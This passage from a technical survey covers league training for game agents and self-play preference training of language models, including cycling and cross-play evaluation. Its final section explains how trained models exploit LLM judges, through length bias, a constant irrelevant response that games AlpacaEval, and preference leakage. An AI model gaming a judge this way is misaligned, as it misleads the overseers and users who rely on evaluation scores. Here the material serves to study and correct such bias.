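Researchers who train agents for competitive games mostly dealt with cycles by changing the opponents, whereas the methods in the last section stop them by changing the update. An agent that faces only its latest version can forget how to beat an older strategy, so these researchers kept frozen copies of past agents in a growing pool, or league, and drew training opponents from it.

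### Learning from a pool of past agents

Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, is the oldest method of this kind. In each round, a player picks the best response to an even mixture of everything the opponent has played so far. Fictitious self-play applies this to learning agents by repeatedly training a new policy against an even mixture of all the earlier ones and adding it to the pool.

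Lanctot and colleagues (2017) generalised the loop in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. Their method goes by the name of policy-space response oracles, where an "oracle" is a training procedure that finds a best response, not a judge. Each round starts from a cross-play table of the $k$ policies in the pool. A rule turns the table into a mixture that gives policy $i$ the weight $\sigma_k(i)$, and training then looks for

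$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_k(i)\, P(\pi \succ \pi_i)$$

The new policy joins the pool, and the next round recomputes the mixture. Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives plain self-play, and equal weights give fictitious self-play. Another option is the Nash mixture of the table, which no policy in the pool can beat. In every case, the amount by which the new policy's score exceeds 50% equals the mixture's exploitability if training finds the best response, and is a lower bound on it otherwise.

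The three-response game shows how much the rule matters. Suppose the pool starts with a policy that always answers $a$. The best response is $b$. The Nash mixture of those two puts all its weight on $b$, so the next addition is $c$. With all three in the pool, the Nash mixture is the Nash policy of the whole game, and the loop ends after two additions. Fictitious play is much slower, even with exact best responses. After 100 policies its mixture is 38% $a$, 30% $b$ and 32% $c$, and an opponent who always answers $b$ still beats it 52.4% of the time. The individual policies never settle, but cycle through $b$, $c$ and $a$ in ever longer streaks. Fictitious play therefore has the same drawback as the averages discussed earlier, because only the mixture becomes safe.

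### AlphaStar's league

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and each sees only part of the map. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained to play the game in 2019, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They trained twelve agents at once, rather than one best response after another, and regularly added frozen copies of them to the league as new members.

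Fictitious self-play wastes many games on old opponents that the agent already beats almost every time. AlphaStar's version, prioritised fictitious self-play, chooses opponents by results. Agent $A$ meets the frozen opponent $B$ with probability

$$\Pr(B) = \frac{f\big(P[A \text{ beats } B]\big)}{\sum_{C} f\big(P[A \text{ beats } C]\big)}$$

where the sum runs over all the candidates. The usual weighting is $f(x) = (1-x)^p$, which favours opponents that $A$ struggles with. Suppose $A$ beats three past agents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. Fictitious self-play would draw each of them a third of the time. With $p = 2$, AlphaStar's rule draws them 1%, 28% and 71% of the time. Weak learners use $f(x) = x(1-x)$ instead, which favours even matches and gives 18%, 50% and 32%.

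The weighting also changes the goal, because an agent trained against an even mixture of opponents can score well on average while losing badly to one rare strategy. If it keeps facing the hardest opponents, it has to learn to beat all of them.

The league has three main agents, one for each of the game's races (its playable factions), plus three main exploiters and six league exploiters.

| Agent | Opponents | When a frozen copy joins the league | Reset |
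|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% current main agents, 50% all past players, 15% past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, or their past versions as easier practice | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Every time |
| League exploiter | All past players | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% chance each time |

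The main agents are the ones meant for use. Exploiters are trained only to expose weaknesses that the main agents can then learn to fix, so an exploiter can succeed with a trick that any prepared opponent would defeat. A reset returns the exploiter to a model that imitates human players, so that it looks for a new weakness instead of getting better at exploiting the last one.

### What the league changed

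Vinyals and colleagues used smaller runs, with one map, one race and no exploiters, to compare ways of choosing opponents. They rated the resulting agents by Elo against a fixed set of test agents. They also recorded each agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over the run.

| Opponents in training | Elo | Win rate against the hardest past version |
|---|---|---|
| Latest agent only (self-play) | 1519 | 46% |
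| All past agents equally (fictitious self-play) | 1143 | 69–71% |
| Past agents, hardest ones favoured | 1273 | 69–71% |
| Half self-play, half hardest past agents | 1540 | 69–71% |

Self-play finished only 21 Elo points behind the best method, a gap that gives the better agent a win probability of about 52%. But there was usually at least one past version that beat the self-play agent in more than half of their games. Fictitious self-play forgot less but had the lowest Elo, probably because it played so many games against opponents it could already beat. The half-and-half mix did well on both measures.

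Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' Elo from 1540 to 1693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1824. On AlphaStar's scale, the total gain of 284 points corresponds to winning about 76% of games against the lower-rated agent. Vinyals and colleagues report the result against the hardest past version only for the runs without exploiters.

In the full league, they counted about 3 million cycles of three agents in which each beat the next at least 70% of the time and at least one was an exploiter, but only about 200 made up entirely of main agents. A league of almost 900 players contains around 120 million trios, so roughly 2.5% were circular by this standard. Cycles remained, but they were concentrated among the exploiters, while newer main agents consistently beat older ones. The Nash mixture of the whole league also put most of its weight on recent players, which is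 further evidence against cycling. That evidence covers only strategies the league had found.

The final agents placed above 99.8% of ranked human players in anonymous online games. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these rankings do not measure how well someone could exploit an agent over repeated games. Researchers later showed that Go programs could be exploited in this way.

The league also depended heavily on human data. Every agent started from a model trained to imitate players in 971,000 recorded games. Reinforcement learning then penalised agents for moving away from that model, much as the reference-policy penalty does in a preference game, and rewarded the main agents for following strategies sampled from human games. Without human data, Elo fell from 1540 to 149, below the 418 of the game's easiest built-in opponent. A league can keep old strategies in play only after its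 agents have found them, and some are hard to find through trial and error. For example, an agent that has mastered ground units gets worse when it first tries air units, and it is very unlikely to chance on the thousands of correct steps needed to make them effective.

League training also took a great deal of computation. Each of the twelve agents used 32 of Google's TPU chips for 44 days, with 16,000 matches running at once.

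### The same league on less hardware

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) tried to reproduce AlphaStar's approach at Tencent in *TStarBot-X*, using 144 graphics processors and only one race on one map. Their league generated data at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate. They first copied AlphaStar's design, with one main agent and four exploiters. The agents kept improving, but in several repetitions the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league built few types of unit.

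Resetting exploiters to the imitation model caused much of the trouble. AlphaStar's exploiters could catch up with the main agents within one training period after a reset. At Tencent, a period with the same number of steps would have taken more than ten days. Exploiters trained for shorter periods could hardly catch up, and an exploiter that always loses to the main agents can't reveal their weaknesses.

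Han and colleagues therefore trained six specialised imitation models, each on human games that featured a particular unit or tactic, and started some exploiters from these models. They also let exploiters continue from a past exploiter that won 20–50% of its games against the main agent, instead of always restarting. In week-long comparisons, this more varied league produced stronger main agents than the direct copy. The main agents improved considerably more when Han and colleagues also added a KL penalty for diverging from the agent's previous saved copy, a moving reference like those in the last section.

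After 57 days of training, TStarBot-X won 35 of 36 games against four expert players, although two of them were playing a race they did not specialise in. On the last day of training, the main agent won more than half its games against every past agent except a few of the newest exploiters.

Scale may not fully explain the narrowness. Han and colleagues found that in AlphaStar's games against humans, its agent for the same race built only four types of unit when the opponent also played that race. They suggest that training on all three races together helps keep strategies varied.

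### A card game with many circles

In *ALPHA-KITTEN*, Ananda Kumar (2026) ran ten leagues on a two-player version of Exploding Kittens, a card game with hidden hands and a lot of luck. The leagues covered five training recipes, each run with two learning algorithms. In each league, the learner played 1.25 million games against a pool of fixed opponents and its own past copies. Kumar mostly selected opponents with the even-match weighting, which AlphaStar reserved for main exploiters and struggling main agents, and used no exploiters.

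The evaluation took another 1.33 million games. Fifty agents first played one another, with 500 games per pair, and the top 20 then played another round with 2,000 games per pair. Among the top 20 from the first tournament, 15% of trios formed a cycle, in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. If a coin flip decided the winner of each pair, the expected rate would be 25%. The rate was much lower in AlphaStar's league, but there an agent had to win at least 70% of its games against another to count as beating it, while here any majority was enough.

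Some of these circles are probably noise. An agent that truly wins 52% of its games against another will still lose a 500-game match about 18% of the time, and Ananda Kumar does not estimate how many circles chance would produce. Upsets are better evidence that one scale does not fit the results. In 26 of the 190 pairs, the lower-rated agent won by more than the margin of error, whereas chance would produce about five such results if all the agents were equally good. But even these upsets can happen without circles. In Xing's earlier example, B had the highest score although A beat it.

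The best agent depended on whether agents were ranked by games won or by opponents beaten. One agent won 58.5% of its games in the 50-agent tournament, more than any other, but came only eighth by number of opponents beaten. It won 76% of its games against its easiest opponent and 37% against its hardest, and large victories raise an agent's rating. Another agent won 57.0% of its games but beat 47 of its 49 opponents. In the second tournament, that agent beat all 19 others. A Nash mixture computed from the second tournament's results would therefore consist of this one agent, regardless of any cycles among the others.

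The choice of training opponents also affected whom an agent could beat. Two recipes differed in a single setting, which made one draw from the fixed opponents alone at least 40% of the time. Its three agents in the top 20 finished 16th, 17th and 20th, an average of 17.7, while the five agents from the other recipe averaged 14th. But the agents trained more often against fixed opponents did better against two language models that played the same game from text descriptions. The language models won 7.3% of games against them and 14.8% against the other recipe's agents.

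Ananda Kumar suggests that varied opponents prepare an agent for unfamiliar play. The benefit may instead come from practice against weak players, since the fixed pool contained many of them and one of the language models won exactly half its games against an opponent that moved at random. The recipe also did best against the random player and a rule-based bot, but both were in its training pool. With one run per combination of recipe and algorithm, the difference could also be luck. Still, the agents' ranks against one another had almost no correlation with their ranks against the language models (−0.12), so ratings within the league were a poor predictor of results outside it.

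### Populations of language models

A league is harder to build for preference training than for StarCraft, where fixed rules decide who wins and an exploiter that beats an agent has found a real weakness in it. In preference training a judge picks the winner, so an exploiter may win by finding a weakness in the judge instead. Training against that exploiter would teach the main model to exploit the same weakness.

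A StarCraft agent can also watch its opponent and respond, so one agent can learn to beat every strategy in a circle. TStarBot-X's main agent, for example, built many Hydralisks, which are strong against flying Mutalisks, when its opponent chose Mutalisks. A language model has to answer without seeing its rival's answer. If no single response to a prompt beats every response in a circle, no policy can either, so AlphaStar's goal of beating the whole league cannot be met on that prompt.

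Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, a different team from the one behind SPPO, train a model against several policies at once. In their theory, a response gains probability according to its average win rate against the whole group. In the main version that they ran, the opponents are past checkpoints of the same model. But the current model writes both answers in every pair, and the past checkpoints $\pi_{t-j}$ enter only through the loss, which pushes

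$$\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi(y^-)} - \sum_j \lambda_j \log\frac{\pi_{t-j}(y^+)}{\pi_{t-j}(y^-)}$$

towards a target, with weights $\lambda_j$. The past checkpoints thus act as reference policies. They hold the new model back, but it never has to beat their answers, as it would in fictitious self-play. With a fixed target, the algebra used earlier for IPO shows that such pairs measure win rates against the current policy only. Near the Nash policy of the three-response game, exact steps with equal weights on the last two policies would still spiral outward. At a step size of 0.3, each loop would be a little under 5% wider than the last, compared with about 20% for plain self-play.

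The experiment could not show whether the method handles cycles. Wu and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B for three rounds on preferences from a reward model, whose scores cannot produce cycles. They measured win rates on standard benchmarks, with GPT-5-mini as the judge, and did not report games between checkpoints. The method scored 57.3% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 56.1% for INPO and 50.2% for the starting model. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, it scored 52.3% against INPO's 48.0%. Moving from two players to three raised the AlpacaEval score by 2.9 points, and a fourth player added only 0.15. Wu and colleagues classify INPO as a three-player method because it uses both the current policy and the starting model as anchors, so the lead over INPO is weak evidence that larger populations help.

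*PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of the judge by using tasks that a computer can check. It trains four teachers and four students, each a small set of extra weights on top of the same frozen 7-billion-parameter coding model. A teacher writes programming puzzles, a student tries to solve them, and running the code shows whether the solutions are correct. The teacher's reward for a valid puzzle is the share of attempts that fail, or zero if they all fail, so impossible puzzles get no reward. Matchmaking favours evenly matched pairs, and every ten steps altered copies of the best performers replace the lowest-rated quarter of each group.

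The baseline was a single model that set and solved its own puzzles. Its solve rate in training rose almost to 100%, but only because its puzzles became trivial; one asked for a number to be multiplied by three. The population had a lower solve rate in training but did better on outside tests, averaging 27.0% against 17.3% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, and 38.2% against 34.1% across seven mathematics benchmarks. Each member received as much training as the single model, so the population received eight times as much in total. But the population's size was probably not the main cause of the gain. One teacher and one student already beat the single model on most benchmarks, and Creus Castanyer and colleagues conclude that separating the two roles mattered most.

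During training, the lead passed back and forth between teachers and students, which Creus Castanyer and colleagues describe as an arms race. The puzzles became more complex and the benchmark scores improved, so at least some of the progress was real. But the lead would also alternate if students forgot how to solve old types of puzzle and teachers went back to them. Testing the final students on the early teachers' puzzles would help show whether this happened. AlphaStar's developers ran a similar test by playing agents against their own past versions. The main PopuLoRA results include neither such a test nor a count of cycles.

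## What has happened when language models were trained this way?

Most self-play preference runs on language models have lasted about three rounds, which is too short to show whether a policy cycles. Scores against fixed opponents usually rose in those runs. In the few longer runs, the gains slowed and sometimes reversed, but no published result shows that cycling was the cause.

### The first results

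In 2024, Wu and colleagues ran SPPO for three rounds on about 60,000 prompts, using PairRM, a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters, as the training judge. On AlpacaEval 2.0, their version of Mistral 7B reached a length-controlled win rate of 28.53% against GPT-4 Turbo, and their version of Llama 3 8B reached 38.77%. Both gained more than 11 points. Length control statistically corrects for the AlpacaEval judge's bias toward long answers. When PairRM compared the checkpoints with one another, newer ones beat older ones. Models trained with iterative DPO and IPO, by contrast, tended to get worse on other benchmarks as their PairRM scores rose.

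DNO appeared in the same year. According to Tsai and colleagues, its developers' largest run lasted six rounds and brought a 7-billion-parameter model to a 33% win rate against GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo also rated the training answers and supplied examples of good ones.

Later work has mostly kept to three rounds. *S-SPPO* (2026), a variant of SPPO, ran three and used PairRM to pick the best checkpoint from each. Picking the best checkpoint makes sense for a developer, but it can hide that a policy has started to move back toward earlier ones. Huang and colleagues also ran three rounds with DSPPO, which changes the game between rounds, so there is no fixed Nash policy to approach.

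| Run | Rounds | Training judge | Test judge | Opponents in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 3 | PairRM | GPT-4 Turbo; PairRM | GPT-4 Turbo; other checkpoints |
| DNO, largest original run | 6 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| COMAL, 1.5-billion model | up to 42 | 8-billion preference model | The same | Best or last checkpoints of other methods |
| COMAL, 7- and 8-billion models | 18 | Two reward models, averaged | The same | Best or last checkpoints of other methods |
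| DNO, independent study | 3 | Mainly GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o and an older GPT-4 |

### Forty-two rounds with one judge

Liu and colleagues, who developed COMAL, did the longest of these runs. They started from Qwen2-1.5B, which they had fine-tuned on example conversations, and took prompts from UltraFeedback, a public set of about 64,000 instructions. Each round used a sixth of the set, so the 42 rounds went through it seven times. The model wrote five answers to each instruction, a preference model called Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B compared them, and the researchers used the best and worst for training.

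The judge used in training also scored the tests, which used the 805 instructions from AlpacaEval. The results are therefore poor evidence of general quality, but they are useful for studying the training dynamics, since a drop in score can't be due to a difference in preferences between the training and test judges.

Liu and colleagues compared plain self-play (iterative IPO), INPO with a weaker penalty, INPO with a stronger penalty, and COMAL. The COMAL run was identical to the INPO run with the weaker penalty for the first 12 rounds, then replaced the reference policy and strengthened the penalty.

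Iterative IPO improved fastest at first. After one pass over the data it fell behind the other methods, and its answers rapidly got longer, which Liu and colleagues read as a sign of instability. It does not seem to have got worse, though. Its best and last checkpoints have identical scores, to two decimals, against all three fixed baselines, so they are almost certainly the same checkpoint.

INPO did get worse, starting after five passes. The table gives win rates for each method's best checkpoint, then its last.

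| Method | Against the starting model | Against one-pass DPO | Against one-pass IPO | Against iterative IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative IPO | 67.3% → 67.3% | 62.4% → 62.4% | 58.8% → 58.8% | – |
| INPO, weaker penalty | 73.7% → 68.6% | 66.2% → 61.1% | 66.5% → 59.9% | 55.3% → 50.9% |
| INPO, stronger penalty | 77.0% → 70.4% | 69.8% → 63.0% | 67.8% → 61.6% | 51.8% → 49.1% |
| COMAL | 74.5% → 74.5% | 70.6% → 67.8% | 68.8% → 65.1% | 55.9% → 54.5% |

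COMAL kept improving into the sixth pass and declined much less afterwards. In comparisons between the best checkpoints, COMAL beat iterative IPO 55.9% of the time, INPO with the stronger penalty 55.2%, and INPO with the weaker penalty 51.3%. The last result, 413 wins in 805 comparisons, has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so it is indistinguishable from a tie. Between the last checkpoints, COMAL's win rates against the same three rivals were 54.5%, 58.4% and 56.8%. COMAL's clearest advantage was therefore that it kept its gains better, which may be partly due to the stronger penalty instead of the new reference.

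Neither cross-play table contains a cycle. But each includes only one checkpoint per method, so neither can show whether any method cycled during training.

### Eighteen rounds on larger models

Liu and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B for 18 rounds, or three passes. When they set the penalty for moving away from the previous policy to the strength that gave the best results, both iterative IPO and INPO deteriorated rapidly on Llama in round 7, but neither did on Qwen2.5. To keep Llama stable, they had to make the penalty about 50 times stronger, which also limited how good the model became.

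The Llama results show how misleading a single opponent can be:

| Model | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against COMAL |
|---|---|---|
| One-pass DPO | 92.4% | 21.4% |
| One-pass IPO | 93.0% | 21.6% |
| INPO, best checkpoint | 92.9% | 35.8% |
| Iterative IPO, best checkpoint | 94.2% | 39.8% |
| COMAL, last checkpoint | 90.4% | – |

COMAL beat all four other methods but had the lowest win rate against the starting model. No Bradley-Terry scores could fit these results. One-pass IPO beat the starting model 93% of the time and COMAL beat one-pass IPO 78% of the time, so Bradley-Terry scores would imply that COMAL beat the starting model 98% of the time. The results contain no cycle, but a developer who measured progress only against the starting model would have ranked COMAL last.

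COMAL's lead also depended on the judge. On benchmarks judged by GPT-4, iterative IPO scored higher than COMAL on Arena-Hard for both models (43.8% against 41.3% for Llama, and 64.5% against 63.0% for Qwen2.5). On AlpacaEval, COMAL led by 2.9 points on Llama and trailed by 0.7 on Qwen2.5. The Llama comparison favored iterative IPO, which was tested at its best checkpoint, while COMAL was tested at its last.

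### An independent study of DNO

Tsai and colleagues at Synopsys, a chip-design software company, rebuilt the practical version of DNO from its published description. They ran the experiments in 2024 and published them in November 2026. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B for three rounds, using a different third of UltraFeedback in each. For every prompt, GPT-4o wrote a teacher answer, then rated that answer and five of the model's own on a scale from 0 to 6. Training used pairs in which the better answer scored at least 5 and the worse one usually scored at least two points lower.

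| Model | Length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o | Against the older GPT-4 | Average answer, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 31.7% | 49.6% | 2,237 |
| After round 1 | 39.0% | 61.4% | 3,281 |
| After round 2 | 41.6% | 64.9% | 3,626 |
| After round 3 | 45.3% | 70.2% | 3,786 |
| Mistral 7B, before training | 6.8% | 18.4% | 1,375 |
| After round 1 | 9.9% | 33.6% | 2,424 |
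| After round 2 | 13.6% | 38.7% | 5,365 |
| After round 3 | 18.4% | 38.2% | 7,506 |

In the last round, Mistral's score against GPT-4o rose by almost five points, while its score against the older GPT-4 fell by half a point (and by 2.3 points without length control). Tsai and colleagues could not tell whether the decline was due to saturation or noise, because they ran each configuration only once. They suggest that training on the teacher's answers may have made Mistral's style more like GPT-4o's. Because GPT-4o was the teacher, annotator, judge and opponent, part of the measured gain may reflect this growing resemblance.

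Replacing GPT-4o as the annotator gave smaller gains that ended sooner. With Llama 3.1 70B rating the answers, the smaller Llama's score against GPT-4o rose from 37.4% to 40.0% and then 40.1%. With Mistral Large as the annotator, Mistral 7B reached 16.4% in the first round and did not exceed that in later rounds.

In a separate set of runs, Tsai and colleagues removed parts of the method. The full version had a length-corrected win rate of 43.9% against GPT-4o, which fell to 37.0% without the teacher answers. Most of that drop comes from the length correction, since the uncorrected win rate fell by less than a point.

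Removing older data had a larger effect. DNO normally mixes in up to 30% of the previous round's training pairs and up to 15% of those from the round before that. A run without these pairs scored 35.0%, compared with 44.9% for a matched run that kept them. Tsai and colleagues suggest that a model no longer trained on old pairs may revert to behavior that earlier rounds had trained out of it, but they had only overall scores, so they could not check this. The number of answers sampled per prompt and the minimum gap in ratings each changed the score by less than 2.5 points.

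Tsai and colleagues' versions of SPPO and online DPO finished at 31.3% and 29.9%, slightly below the untrained Llama's 31.7%. This is weak evidence against either method, because both gaps are small for single runs and the team tuned only the learning rate. Tsai and colleagues draw no conclusion about either method.

The study also shows how far the practical method departs from the theory. In theory, the training target for a pair can't exceed $\sigma(1)$, or about 73%, because two win rates can't differ by more than 1. The practical loss treats the target as 100%. DNO's developers justify this by rescaling the rewards and keeping only pairs with a large gap, but a two-point gap on GPT-4o's rating scale is not a measured gap in win rate. The sampled answers go out of date during a round, because the model changes while it trains on them. Tsai and colleagues never tested the even mixture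 of policies, which is the only policy the guarantee covers.

GPT-4o gave each answer a single score, which puts a more basic limit on what the study can show about cycles. The new training pairs for a prompt always followed a ranking, so they couldn't form a cycle even if GPT-4o's pairwise preferences would have.

### What caused the late declines?

Cycling is the explanation that the theory suggests first, but the judge in the Llama run could not have caused it. Liu and colleagues averaged the win probabilities from two reward models to imitate disagreement among annotators. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the score differences between two answers under the two models, the judge's preference is

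$$P(y \succ y') = \tfrac12\,\sigma(d_1) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(d_2)$$

Since $1 - \sigma(d_2) = \sigma(-d_2)$, this exceeds ½ exactly when $d_1 + d_2 > 0$. The judge therefore always prefers the answer with the higher total score, and its preferences on a prompt can't form a cycle. Exact self-play would settle on the answer with the highest total, so cyclic preferences don't explain the deterioration in round 7.

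The judge in the 42-round run compared answers in pairs, so its preferences could have been cyclic. But INPO's last checkpoints did worse than its best ones against all four fixed opponents, by 2.7 to 6.8 points. A cycling policy would more likely do worse against some opponents and better against others. This only suggests that INPO wasn't cycling, because the four opponents all came from the same starting model and may have had similar weaknesses.

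Liu and colleagues suspect that INPO had begun to converge or overfit. A model that had overfitted to the judge's quirks should have kept scoring well, because the same judge scored the test. Overfitting to the training prompts could make a model do worse on new ones, and the timing on Llama fits this, since round 7 was the first to reuse old prompts. However, Qwen2.5 had no trouble at the same point.

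*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports on four rounds of ordinary RLHF, most of them repeated with eight random seeds. The gap between the reward model's score and true quality shrank over the rounds, and the gains levelled off after about three. These results are only partly comparable with those of Liu and colleagues, because iterated RLHF retrains its reward model as it goes, while Liu and colleagues kept one judge throughout.

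Iterative IPO's answers grew longer as it lost ground, but length alone can't be enough to cause such a loss. In the DNO study, Mistral's answers became more than five times as long while its score against GPT-4o kept rising. Comparing early and late checkpoints on answers of similar length would help separate the two effects.

A shift in the training data is a plausible explanation. Each round trains on answers from the latest model, so the data no longer includes mistakes that the model has stopped making, and training no longer discourages them. Tsai and colleagues saw a ten-point loss without older pairs, which fits this explanation, although the result comes from a single pair of runs. This kind of forgetting could make a model cycle even if the judge's preferences were perfectly consistent.

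The size of the updates may matter most on Llama, where a stronger penalty prevented the collapse. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that online IPO, a close relative of these methods, converges if the penalty meets a stability condition, and notes that it may be unstable otherwise. INPO has a similar limit. With Liu and colleagues' penalty setting, exact steps in the three-response game no longer converge once the step size passes about 3.7. The 42-round runs used step sizes of 100 and 500, although the low learning rate kept the real steps small. A stronger penalty would also slow overfitting and the growth in length, so the Llama result does not prove that large steps caused the collapse.

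### How would a cycle show up?

Any of the causes above could lower the average score. Playing the checkpoints of one run against each other can distinguish them, because they produce different patterns in the resulting cross-play table.

| What happened in training | Latest checkpoint against recent ones | Latest checkpoint against old ones |
|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | Wins | Wins by more |
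| Settling | About 50% | Beats those from before it settled |
| General decline | Loses | Loses to the peak, and may still beat the earliest |
| Cycle | Wins | Loses to some, then beats still older ones |

A single ranking of the checkpoints still fits the whole table if the policy is in general decline, with the best checkpoint somewhere in the middle, but no ranking fits a cycle. When a policy circles near the Nash policy of a game like the three-response one, it beats its versions from less than half a loop ago and loses to those from between half a loop and a full loop ago, so the wins and losses form diagonal bands across the table.

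The bands may be faint. In the three-response game, a policy circling with very small steps would beat its starting version at most about 55% of the time, when $c$ was common, and only about 45% of the time later, when $a$ had taken over. With 805 prompts, a five-point difference from 50% is about three standard errors. A real model also answers many prompts. If it circles on them, the circles would have different lengths and starting points and could cancel out in the average, so the table would need a breakdown by prompt or type of prompt.

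Some apparent cycles would also come from chance rather than from the judge's preferences. Three equally good checkpoints will form a cycle by chance a quarter of the time, so a real one should reappear on new prompts. Averaging over prompts can also create a cycle, as pooling the votes of Ana, Bob and Carla did, if the judge ranks the checkpoints differently on coding prompts, essays and advice. That kind of cycle would still show that training was trading one skill for another.

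Researchers who train game-playing agents already make such tables. *ShuttleArena* (2026) played the checkpoints of a simulated badminton agent against a fixed pool of opponents, 200 rallies at a time. Later checkpoints usually beat earlier ones. Win rates near 50% had a margin of error of about 7 points, so some of the exceptions may be noise.

*Field-Time Transformers* (2026) did this on a larger scale for Dark Chess, a chess variant in which players see only part of the board. All 21 checkpoints played one another, with 512 games per pair, and Elo ratings were fitted to the results. When the checkpoints then played a separate search program, the one from a quarter of the way through training did better than its rating predicted, and the final one did worse. The agent appeared to improve more when measured against its own earlier checkpoints than against the search program.

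No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have looked for a cycle in this way over a long language-model run. Horwitz and colleagues' 2026 cross-play tables compare different training methods rather than successive checkpoints. SPPO's checkpoints were compared with each other, but three rounds would reveal only a very fast cycle. Even the three-response game needed about 100 rounds per loop, and nobody knows how long a loop would take in a real model. The published runs therefore don't show whether cycling happens at scale.

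The number of comparisons required is an obstacle to such tests in general. Xu and colleagues point out that each model added to a full round-robin has to be compared with every model already there, instead of with one baseline. But a round-robin would have been manageable for the 42-round run. In each round, Liu and colleagues had their judge compare all ten pairs among five answers to some 10,000 prompts, for a total of more than four million comparisons over the run. Comparing all 42 checkpoints and the starting model with one another on 805 prompts, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, would take about 1.5 million.

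## When does a model win by exploiting the judge?

Self-play can converge and still leave users no better off, because the guarantees described so far hold only for the judge used in training. Suppose a model can answer a prompt briefly or at length, the two answers are equally good, and the judge picks the longer one 65% of the time. These preferences contain no cycle, and the Nash policy always gives the long answer because it beats the short one. With more than two lengths and the same bias, the policy would give the longest answer the model is allowed to write.

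Training with the multiplicative weights update converges to the long answer. The long answer's win rate is always 15 percentage points above the short one's, so its log-odds rise by $0.15\eta$ per round. Starting from an even split, with the step size of 0.3 used earlier, the long answer reaches a probability of 99% after just over 100 rounds. The policy then beats its starting version about 57% of the time, and its exploitability has fallen from 7.5 percentage points to almost zero. Users have gained nothing, and if they preferred short answers, the same run would have made the model worse.

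Cycling and exploitation are therefore separate failures. A cycle is visible in the training judge's verdicts, because the latest checkpoint loses to some older ones. In the length example, newer checkpoints always beat older ones, so only a different measure of quality can reveal the problem.

A model can also cycle and exploit the judge at the same time, if the judge's bias depends on the opposing answer. Suppose people like three answers of 100, 200 and 300 words equally. The judge finds the longer of two answers more thorough, unless it is three times as long as the other, in which case the judge finds it padded. The 300-word answer then beats the 200-word one, which beats the 100-word one, which beats the 300-word one. Under plain self-play, the model's answers would grow longer, suddenly become short and start growing again.

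### Length bias and its correction

The 65% figure is realistic. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4 Turbo as both the baseline and the judge. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible, and the detailed answers beat its ordinary ones 64.3% of the time. When they asked it to be concise, the concise answers won only 22.9% of the time. Some of the extra detail may have been useful, but a benchmark is easy to game if one line of instructions can change the win rate this much.

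Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts on a model $m$ against the baseline $b$:

$$P(m \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh(d/s) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\Big)$$

The first two symbols, $\theta_m$ and $\theta_b$, are the two models' general strengths. The middle term depends on $d/s$, where $d$ is the difference in length between the two answers and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. After fitting, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate to estimate how the model would have done with answers as long as the baseline's. In the 65% example, the length term would be about 0.62, and removing it would bring the win rate back to 50%.

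The correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6% and raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Among the 15 highest-ranked models, the three that fell furthest dropped eight places each. All three had names that included PairRM, the preference model that also served as SPPO's training judge. Dubois and colleagues consider the wider pattern of losses among tuned open models consistent with those models having exploited the benchmark's bias towards length.

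Some of the bias survives the correction. Claude 2.1 still gained five points when asked for more detail, and *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that changing a model's target length could move its corrected score between 23% and 29%. The regression also works only if the length of a model's answers varies relative to the baseline's. If one model's answers were always longer by about the same amount, the regression could not separate length from quality, and it would probably attribute much of the advantage to quality because it penalizes large length terms.

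The judge also has weaknesses other than length. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), a model that gave every prompt the same irrelevant response reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

### Judges that favour related models

A judge may also favour a model trained on the judge's writing, an effect called preference leakage. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. The same three models then judged the students against each other.

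Their leakage score measures how far a judge's rating of its own student exceeds the average of two judges' ratings. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives that student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The score averages this with the same calculation for Gemini's student, so it is a relative measure and not a number of win-rate points. With Mistral 7B as the student, GPT-4o and Gemini produced these scores:

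| Relation between the judge and the source of the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Source had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers when asked, but a small text classifier told the three students apart 82% of the time. Much of the effect seems to come from style. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove stylistic habits, the score for one pair of judges fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

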